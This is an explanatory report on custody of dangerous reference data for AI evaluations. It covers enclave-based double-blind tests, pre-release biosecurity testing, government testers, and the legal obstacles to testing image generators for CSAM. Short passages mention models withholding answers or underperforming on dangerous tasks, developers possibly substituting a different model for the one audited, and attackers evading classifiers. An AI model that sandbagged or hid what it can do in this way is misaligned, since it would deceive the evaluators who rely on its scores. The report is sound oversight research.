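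In an AI test, the private inputs are a model and a set of questions instead of two bank balances. Both millionaires could read the whole program, but a developer's code for running the model and an evaluator's code for scoring it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code from the other. Software in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out.

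### A trial with public data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential data.

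Each organisation kept its material on its own server and supplied a mock version in the same format. A researcher could write and try out the test code on the mock versions without seeing the real model or questions. Before approving the test, both organisations reviewed the code and could check the enclave's attestation. OpenMined's software then sent the model and questions over an encrypted channel to the enclave on Microsoft's cloud, ran the test, gave the results to the researcher who had started it, and shut the enclave down.

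With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent nearly all the remaining time reaching agreement, even though the test had only five rows of data and no secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues regard this negotiation as the main thing to shorten.

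The trial protected the test questions better than the test methods. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its dataset. The researcher could see the model's full design, which was already public.

Beers and Toner point out that the enclave is also meant to hide secret information, for example about biological weapons, from the company that owns the model. This is its main advantage for a hazard test, because an evaluator who sends dangerous questions to a model through the company's ordinary service gives the company a copy of them.

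Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's trials up to that point, the owner of the system under study could veto any research question, so they suggest that legislation should compel companies to allow important research. They also list, as a possible future feature, a way to stop a company from substituting a different model for the audited one. Attestation can prove that the enclave ran the agreed test, but if the company supplied the wrong model, the result is not evidence about the product that customers use.

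### A private test of a private model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both the model and the questions were actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main purpose is to prevent contamination, in which a model trains on the test questions and then scores better than it should. Trask and colleagues, in the tests' technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

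Keeping the questions secret also prevents a developer from using them as a forget set, as it could with a public proxy test such as WMDP. A low score is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

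Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides request the signed report and check which software the enclave is running.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or prompts.
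5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they have agreed.

AVERI encrypted the AILuminate prompts, decrypted the model's replies, and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies, and neither evaluator could see the model's parameters. A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate figures, but in the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff read the individual replies.

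For hazardous knowledge, it matters whether someone sees a model's replies or only aggregate figures. If a model without safeguards answers a dangerous question correctly, whoever marks the reply will read the hazardous knowledge in it. In the AILuminate test, the enclave was meant to keep dangerous material from the developer and the cloud company, but the evaluator still had access to it. Judging whether replies are harmful also does not test whether a model lacks the knowledge, because it rewards refusals even when the model knows the answer.

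The enclave probably slowed the test very little. *Double Blind Evals* cites a slowdown of under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, not from a measurement during the test. As in 2024, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection. The first is that AVERI could not inspect all the code. The program that ran Gemini used some of Google's own components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, the software could not confirm that every hidden part used only operations from the agreed list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

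Second, nobody outside Google can reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But every build uses private signing keys, so someone who compiles the public code gets a different file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not reproduce its hash by compiling the source code.

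Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The main assumption behind enclaves is that the cloud company has no strong reason to work against the customer, and that assumption is weaker here because the cloud company belonged to the same group as the developer under test. The announcement states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them if its cloud services and the uninspected code behaved as described.

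The 2024 trial used a more independent host. Its enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute had to rely on the other's computers. But the trial had no real secrets to protect, and the Gemini tests, which did, depended on the developer's own cloud. Neither shows how well an enclave run by an independent company protects dangerous questions from a developer.

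The Gemini model also ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Larger models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. In the report on the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal something about the model. They called for research on the problem.

The 2024 trial and the published account of the Gemini tests covered only questions and replies, but enclaves could eventually support more thorough tests. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a level of access at which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. This would let an evaluator run the probes and relearning tests that researchers use on unlearned models, though the evaluator would still need material from the forget set. Tlaie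 and Farrell treat enclaves as one of several safeguards, along with supervised visits to the developer's premises and legal agreements.

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Arms control has a similar problem. Suppose a treaty requires a country, the host, to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, and an inspector must first confirm that each one is genuine. According to the 2018 paper *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, the host fears that an adversary who learned a warhead's design could tune its defences to it, while the inspector fears that the host will dismantle fakes and keep the real weapons in a secret reserve. Concern about leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

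Most proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows the inspector only a verdict. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers complicate inspections and are difficult to certify. An information barrier is much like a secure enclave, since both sides have to trust a machine that handles the secret.

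The same researchers described a way to avoid measuring the secret at all in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) published in *Nature*. The inspector passes neutrons through an object and counts how many reach each detector behind it, much as an X-ray machine makes an image. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of a trusted reference warhead. At each point, the final count is

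(*M* − *R*) + *T* = *M* + (*T* − *R*),

where *M* is a fixed maximum, *R* is the number of neutrons that pass through the reference at that point, and *T* is the number that pass through the object under test. If the objects are identical, the count is *M* everywhere, apart from random variation.

In slides on the method, Glaser (2015) uses a maximum count of 5,000. Suppose 3,200 neutrons pass through the reference at one point and 900 at a denser one. The host preloads the detectors with counts of 1,800 and 4,100. A genuine warhead adds 3,200 and 900, so both detectors show 5,000, and the inspector cannot tell which point was denser. A fake that lets through 3,600 neutrons at the first point produces a count of 5,400 there. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares a successful match to laying a photographic positive over its negative, which leaves a flat grey image.

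A dishonest host could load the detectors with the negative of the fake instead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object under test. If the host prepared one set for the real warhead and the other for the fake, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them and exposing the mismatch. After *n* rounds, the chance of catching the host is

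1 − (½)^*n*,

or 50% after one round and about 97% after five, for which Glaser's slides give 95%.

The 2014 paper relied on calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed with real detectors that the method can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors contained no electronics, so neither side had to worry about hidden circuits. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a newer design that places a mask of unknown composition in the beam, so the inspector can make the comparison but cannot work out the weapon's properties.

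Each of these designs needs an authentic reference, because the measurement shows only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, another copy of the same fake will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes this point about all such measurements and suggests that the inspector could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. The inspector would trust that warhead because of where it came from, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

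Tests of AI models need authentic references too. Bricman's auditor trusts the hidden answers because several experts agree on them. In an enclave test, the developer cannot read the prompts, so it has to trust that the evaluator chose good ones. The evaluator has to trust that the developer supplied the right model. A developer could submit a different model from the one it sells, just as a host could submit a fake warhead.

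The comparison with warheads is less helpful for showing that something is absent. A warhead's effect on a neutron beam depends only on its shape and materials, so a result that differs from the reference is strong evidence that the object is not the same. A model's wrong answer is weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because the model may be withholding an answer it can produce, and hiding the reference data does not help evaluators detect this.

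The warhead designs may also require the host to keep a reference until the end of verification. If a treaty abolished an entire type of warhead, the host could dismantle nearly all of them, but it would have to keep one as the reference until the inspector had checked all the others.

### Who is spared the knowledge

Each design spares some parties the secret and leaves it with others.

| Design | Spared the secret | Still holds it |
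|---|---|---|
| Hashed benchmark | The auditor, developers and the public, who see only the questions | The experts who wrote and answered the questions |
| 2024 trial, if the questions had been secret | Anthropic and Microsoft | The UK institute |
| Gemini test with AILuminate prompts | Google, if the enclave worked as described | AVERI, MLCommons and the suppliers of the prompts |
| Gemini test in Singapore | Google, if the enclave worked as described | The Singapore institute |
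| Warhead comparison | The inspector | The host |

The warhead comparison keeps the inspected party's secret from the inspector, whereas the enclave tests are meant to keep the evaluator's secret from the developer. An enclave can therefore reduce the number of organisations that have a copy of the dangerous questions, but the evaluator still needs one. Because the enclave deletes its copy after each run, a government institute or group of experts has to store the original until the next test.

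## Who holds dangerous reference data, and under what rules

The holder of dangerous reference data today may be a government agency, a non-profit with expert staff, or the company that built the model. Each has its own rules about who may see the material.

### Government holders

Nuclear weapons design probably has the strictest custodian. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Its specialists tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give out information that could help someone make a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had been in a top secret environment before. Testing the model there let the agency's staff use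 what they knew without telling the company. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that wanted to run their own tests.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to have it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts similar to examples from NNSA and sent back the classifier's results. NNSA then checked whether they matched the labels it expected. This process kept both NNSA's secrets and users' conversations private.

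The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its verdicts were correct. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these made up

(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) = 73%

of the test. The absence of false alarms therefore rests on about a quarter of a few hundred prompts. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second stage of review then cleared.

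These figures describe a filter on conversations, not Claude's knowledge. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, regards Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She may be right, although a model can sometimes infer facts that were not in its training data. The people best placed to settle the question, who know the secrets and have seen Claude's answers, have not published their findings.

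The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers a wider range of national security risks. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement names the companies that signed but does not give results or describe any tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also runs a separate platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas.

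The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, publishes more about its collection. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, and the best models beat them by up to 60%. AISI does not name the models or companies, and it withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that AISI uses the findings in its work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts.

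Some tests require fine-tuning the model as well as good questions. AISI notes that it often cannot fine-tune the models it examines. In those cases, it cannot run a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's, whatever reference data it holds.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, writes its own tests and runs them on new models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how an outside evaluator can combine a permanent collection of tests with temporary access to a model that has hazardous knowledge.

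| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to OpenAI's model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model to the public |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its results |

The assessment took 18 days and ended four days before the release. For an earlier, shorter assessment, SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

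OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that can block a request or an answer. SecureBio received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards switched on. One version, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. The versions refused very different shares of the requests on a high-risk test about evading the security checks on synthetic DNA orders.

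| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Outside classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Outside classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on this test. The public version's refusals would have hidden this ability. The high score also served as a positive control for the test.

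The 2.1% refusal rate was the most important finding. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test even with the classifiers off, so SecureBio told the company that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. A week after the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied the updated version that refused every request. The fault had no effect while the classifiers were working, but an attacker might get past them, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

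SecureBio published the names of its tests, the scores and comparisons with human experts, but not the questions. On VCT, a virology test of practical laboratory knowledge, the first version of the model scored about 61% with its classifiers off, while the experts scored 21.6%. The model's score leaves out questions it refused, so it measures what the model knows when it answers, not how much help an ordinary user would get. On other biology tests, some scores were higher than those of earlier models and others were lower, and SecureBio concluded that the model's biological abilities were not a distinct step up.

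When an assessment like this ends, the evaluator still has its tests but needs the developer's permission to use the model without safeguards again. If SecureBio wrote a better test next year, it could run that test on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra at any time, but it would have to ask OpenAI for access to find out what the model knew behind its safeguards.

SecureBio also has a reason to keep its prompts after a model's release. BioTIER, its test of refusals, contains 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the same models responded differently when given the same prompts again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, while Grok 4.7's fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while refusing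 almost as many hazardous ones as before. The changes came mostly from classifiers that developers run separately from the models. If SecureBio had deleted the prompts after each model's first test, it could not have distinguished these changes from differences between old and new prompts.

### Developers as custodians

A developer that tests for dangerous abilities needs some of the same material and also has the unprotected model. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, describes how the company used an earlier version of the model with its training against harmful answers removed. Anthropic ran tests from SecureBio and others, and had panels of experts in virology and in chemical and biological defence work through possible attacks with the model.

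Anthropic published the experts' ratings and the scales they used, but not the plans they rated, so it is hard for outsiders to judge disagreements between the experts. Two chemistry experts considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. The third expert may have asked about a harder problem, or the model may have done badly on that expert's problem, but only Anthropic and its panel have seen the material that would show which.

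Even tests of the version without safeguards can understate what the model knows. Anthropic noticed that this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. The company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions, but an evaluator trying to verify that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would have to rule it out, since a low score could again reflect a remaining tendency to refuse.

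Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore treats the model as if it could, and does not claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. Its protections include classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model's parameters. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra likewise indicate that the model has a good deal of dangerous knowledge behind its safeguards. Custodians now use their collections mainly to measure how much a model knows and how well it refuses. They have published much less evidence that any leading model lacks hazardous knowledge.

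### Rules for storing and sharing

The most detailed public rules come from SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. SecureBio has also added rules of its own. Together, the standard and these rules cover most of the ways a custodian can limit what others learn.

Grading material by danger is the usual starting point. SecureBio sorts its BioTIER prompts into three tiers:

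- topics with the potential for catastrophe, on which it wants models to restrict their answers;
- risky research topics, open to verified researchers;
- harmless or borderline biology, open to everyone.

The tiers describe who should receive a model's answers, and SecureBio also uses them to help decide what goes into a report. It withholds anything in the two upper tiers, and anything that people it consults in universities, civil society and government consider hazardous. If it removes something, it must say whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but has no authority to hide a bad result.

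A custodian can also keep a test's answers separate from its questions. When SecureBio runs private tests on a company's behalf, it does not give the company the solutions or other scoring information. Anthropic, however, runs VCT on its own models and has updated the software it uses to do so, which suggests that at least part of that test exists in more than one place.

SecureBio also keeps a portion of each test entirely to itself and compares

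gap = score on shared tasks − score on reserved tasks.

A large positive gap suggests that the model has trained on the shared tasks. A negative gap, where the model does worse on the shared tasks than on the reserved ones, could mean that the developer removed only the knowledge that the shared tasks cover. Differences are harder to detect when the custodian reserves fewer tasks. With 100 reserved questions and a score of 60%, the margin of error is almost 10 percentage points, so a small leak would not show.

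Companies receive only overall figures from the private tests, so that they cannot find individual tasks and train on them. They also promise not to train on any part of the tests. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke that promise, and it reserves the right to refuse a test if the protections are inadequate. Outsiders have little information with which to check SecureBio's claim, because publishing a full description of the procedures would help a thief.

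Rules about the people who handle this data are less specific. NNSA can rely on government security clearances, and CAISI's agreements provide for classified work. SecureBio's published principles do not describe how it vets its staff or the experts who write its questions. They also set no deadline for deleting a test, whereas EU law sets one for the sensitive data used in bias audits.

### The dispute over concentration

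If somebody has to keep the material, it might seem safest to give all of it to one well-guarded body. Suppose that every holder has a 1% chance each year of losing its collection to a thief or through carelessness, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so within *t* years is

1 − 0.99^(*nt*).

Over ten years, this comes to about 10% for one holder and 63% for ten. Nobody can recall a file once it has spread.

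However, ten holders need not store the same files. If each wrote and kept a different tenth of the questions, a single leak would expose only a tenth of them, and the average share lost over ten years would be about 10%, the same as with one holder. Splitting a collection limits the harm if the danger grows with the amount that leaks, but does little good if one item is enough for a catastrophe. The 10% figure also holds only if all holders are equally careful, and a small organisation may be easier to steal from than a weapons agency.

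The drawback of concentrating the data in a few organizations is that few people can check the results. Checking matters because scores can change with the software used to run a test. When Anthropic updated its software for running VCT, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order even though the models and the test were the same. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. They are about as large as the three points by which GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor in SecureBio's report, so that gain may not be meaningful either.

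Anthropic also found that the automatic grading in a SecureBio test on evading DNA checks can reject approaches that might be valid and accept ones that would not work. The company plans to stop reporting the test because it doubts that the scores reflect real-world success. It could make this criticism because it had run the test itself, while someone who read only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

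Defenders of restricted custody can answer that a second competent holder can check a result without publishing the data. Anthropic's criticism supports them, since Anthropic had access and gave the public no dangerous details. But this argument calls for at least two holders, preferably with different interests, because a developer has an obvious reason to find fault with a test that makes its model look dangerous.

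Trust is a separate problem, because even a second holder's verdict convinces only people who trust both holders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem about a June 2026 presidential order on advanced AI, which sets up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the article objects that no outside expert can catch errors. The same objection would apply to a classified collection of biological questions.

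The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who work with the agencies, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time and cost, which the article describes as manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. The proposal would improve on a single agency checking its own work, but the public would still have to trust institutions that the same government pays.

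Secrecy about procedures makes this unnecessarily hard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The need to protect dangerous questions does not explain why the rules for who tests what should also be secret. AISI and SecureBio describe their methods in some detail without revealing their most dangerous tasks.

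A sole custodian can also lose access to the models. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Salem (2026) points out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that NNSA's work on nuclear questions was among the projects affected. NNSA still had its knowledge, but the political dispute made it uncertain whether the agency could keep using that knowledge on Anthropic's models.

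The UK institute ran into a similar difficulty in September. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, had come out on 22 September. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Having holders in several countries protects against any one of them failing only if they can all obtain the models.

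Finally, a collection contains only the threats its writers thought of, and if there were only one collection, no other tester would notice its gaps. A central body could reduce this risk by asking many experts for ideas. CAISI, for example, hears regularly from a taskforce of specialists from across the US government. But to find the gaps, the experts would need a list of what the collection already covers, and that list is itself an attention hazard. Evaluators who write their questions separately can find different gaps without exchanging lists. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing on one test, and OpenAI changed the model after hearing of it, which is modest evidence that an outside collection adds something.

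On balance, these arguments favour having a few independent holders rather than one or many. The case for a single holder is strongest for material such as weapon designs, where one leaked item could do grave harm, and weakest for questions about general laboratory skill.

### The last smallpox stocks

Public health officials have argued over a similar choice for decades. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over, until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO inspects both laboratories and must approve research on the live virus. In 1996 its member states recommended destroying the remaining stocks in June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed the destruction.

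Those who wanted to destroy the smallpox stocks argued that laboratories no longer needed them. Scientists had published complete genetic sequences of the virus in the 1990s, and with a sequence and harmless viral fragments, a laboratory can recognise smallpox if it returns. Those who wanted to keep the stocks replied that a sequence cannot show whether a new drug or vaccine works against the living virus. Somebody might also have kept an undeclared sample. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

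Nobody can use old test scores to test a new model, so they have the same limitation as the published sequences. Smallpox custody is stricter in one respect, because WHO oversees what both holders do with the virus, while SecureBio, Anthropic and the government institutes largely set their own rules. The virus is also easier to secure, because a thief has to enter a guarded laboratory to take a sample, whereas someone can copy a file of questions and leave the original in place.

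Publishing the smallpox sequences weakened the case for keeping the virus stocks, but it also weakened the case for destroying them, because destroying the samples would not remove the sequences from libraries and databases. AI raises the same difficulty for controls on dangerous tools. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and what this means for controls on access to them. SecureBio ran a similar test on GPT-6.2 Astra. The version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the tasks, and the model sometimes outperformed the published originals. If an agent can reconstruct a tool from a scientific paper, restricting access to the tool stops only people who do not have such an agent.

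## When possessing the reference material is a crime

SecureBio can lawfully write dangerous biology questions and keep them for years, but creating or possessing images of child sexual abuse is generally a crime, even for research. This makes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the hardest existing case for evaluators. They want to know whether an image generator, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, learned from such material and whether it can produce it, but checking either directly seems to break the law.

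### Searching a dataset for known images

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, each paired with text. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, had filtered it automatically, but 404 Media reported that its leaders knew illegal images might have got through.

For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for illegal images without looking at them, relying mainly on hash lists. Organisations with legal authority to handle the images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, confirm that a reported image is illegal and add its hash to a list. Everyone else can then check files against the list without seeing the originals.

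The kind of hash that hides Bricman's test answers can't match a resized picture to the original, so image lists also contain perceptual hashes, which barely change when a picture is resized. A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A program might then treat two pictures as a match if their 64 digits differ in at most five places.

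This tolerance produces some false matches. If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would match with probability

[C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 5)] ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹³,

where C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* places out of 64. That is tiny, but comparing five billion pictures with a list of one million hashes takes 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, which would give about 2,250 false matches. Practical systems use longer hashes and make fewer mistakes. Even so, somebody has to confirm the matches, and only a body with legal authority can do that by looking.

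The researchers therefore reported their matches to the National Center, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The search found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. That is roughly one confirmed image in five million. Someone inspecting pictures at random would have to look at about 15 million for a 95% chance of finding one.

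The count was a lower bound. The researchers checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), and a hash list contains only images that somebody has already found and reported.

LAION took its datasets offline after the study. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from several child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford researchers had confirmed. The additional lists more than doubled the number of matches, and there is no way to know how many unlisted images remain.

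Cleaning the public list of links didn't remove the copies people had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory urged people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or clean them with the help of intermediaries. The observatory also wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, since removing a picture from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

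### Images that no list contains

Hash lists work well as a public tool. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to have them removed, offers a version for small businesses called *Image Intercept*.

But AI-made images are new, and each one is missing from the lists until somebody finds it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*). In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, finalised rules that require large platforms to detect CSAM in public posts even if nobody has fingerprinted it. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

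A platform needs a classifier to detect images that aren't on a list. It can buy or borrow one, but a custodian must have confirmed examples to test it on, as with filters for dangerous biology.

### The legal trap for American testers

Searching a training dataset does not show what the finished model can do. An image generator can make pictures unlike any in its training data, so a model trained on no illegal images might still be able to produce them. The direct way to check is to ask the model for one. If it refuses, the tester has broken no law but has learned only that this request failed. If it complies, the test has detected the capability, but the tester may have broken the law by creating an illegal image.

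United States federal law on child sexual abuse imagery has no general exception for research. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) discusses the constitutional limits on prosecution. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images that involve no real child, although such images remain illegal if they are obscene. A tester cannot know before an AI model generates an image whether it will be illegal, since it may resemble a real child or be legally obscene.

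According to Tech Policy Press, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposed in 2025 that Congress create a safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution when they rigorously test their own models for CSAM. She argues that current law deters companies from running such tests because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

This legal problem remained unsolved in January 2026, when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok prompted her to call for immediate hearings in Congress. Newser reports that she compared the situation with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department did not protect good-faith researchers until 2022, after major Russian attacks. The comparison supports her claim that governments can protect testers without legalising the underlying crime. But it is imperfect, because a test that gets a model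 to generate CSAM creates illegal material, whereas a security researcher can report a flaw without creating any.

Developers want the protection too. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". OpenAI would benefit from the lower legal risk, but the proposal would also remove a company's best excuse for not testing.

The main objection to any safe harbour is that an offender could claim to have been testing. Requiring testers to get permission beforehand would largely answer this objection, and Britain has chosen this approach.

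### Britain's authorised testers

British law forbids AI-made CSAM as well as photographic CSAM, and has less room for exceptions than American law. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two systems. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers who accidentally produced an illegal image would commit an offence.

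On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for approved testers because the criminal law was impeding checks on AI models. The *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes the problem: "Developers cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify the effectiveness of any interventions."

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and the sections on testing came into force two months later. They do not protect anyone by themselves. Before a company can rely on the defence:

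1. ministers must draft regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers;
2. both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft;
3. the Secretary of State must authorise the tester.

Ministers do not appear to have made any such regulations by late 2026. If they had not, companies still lacked the protection the government had announced a year earlier.

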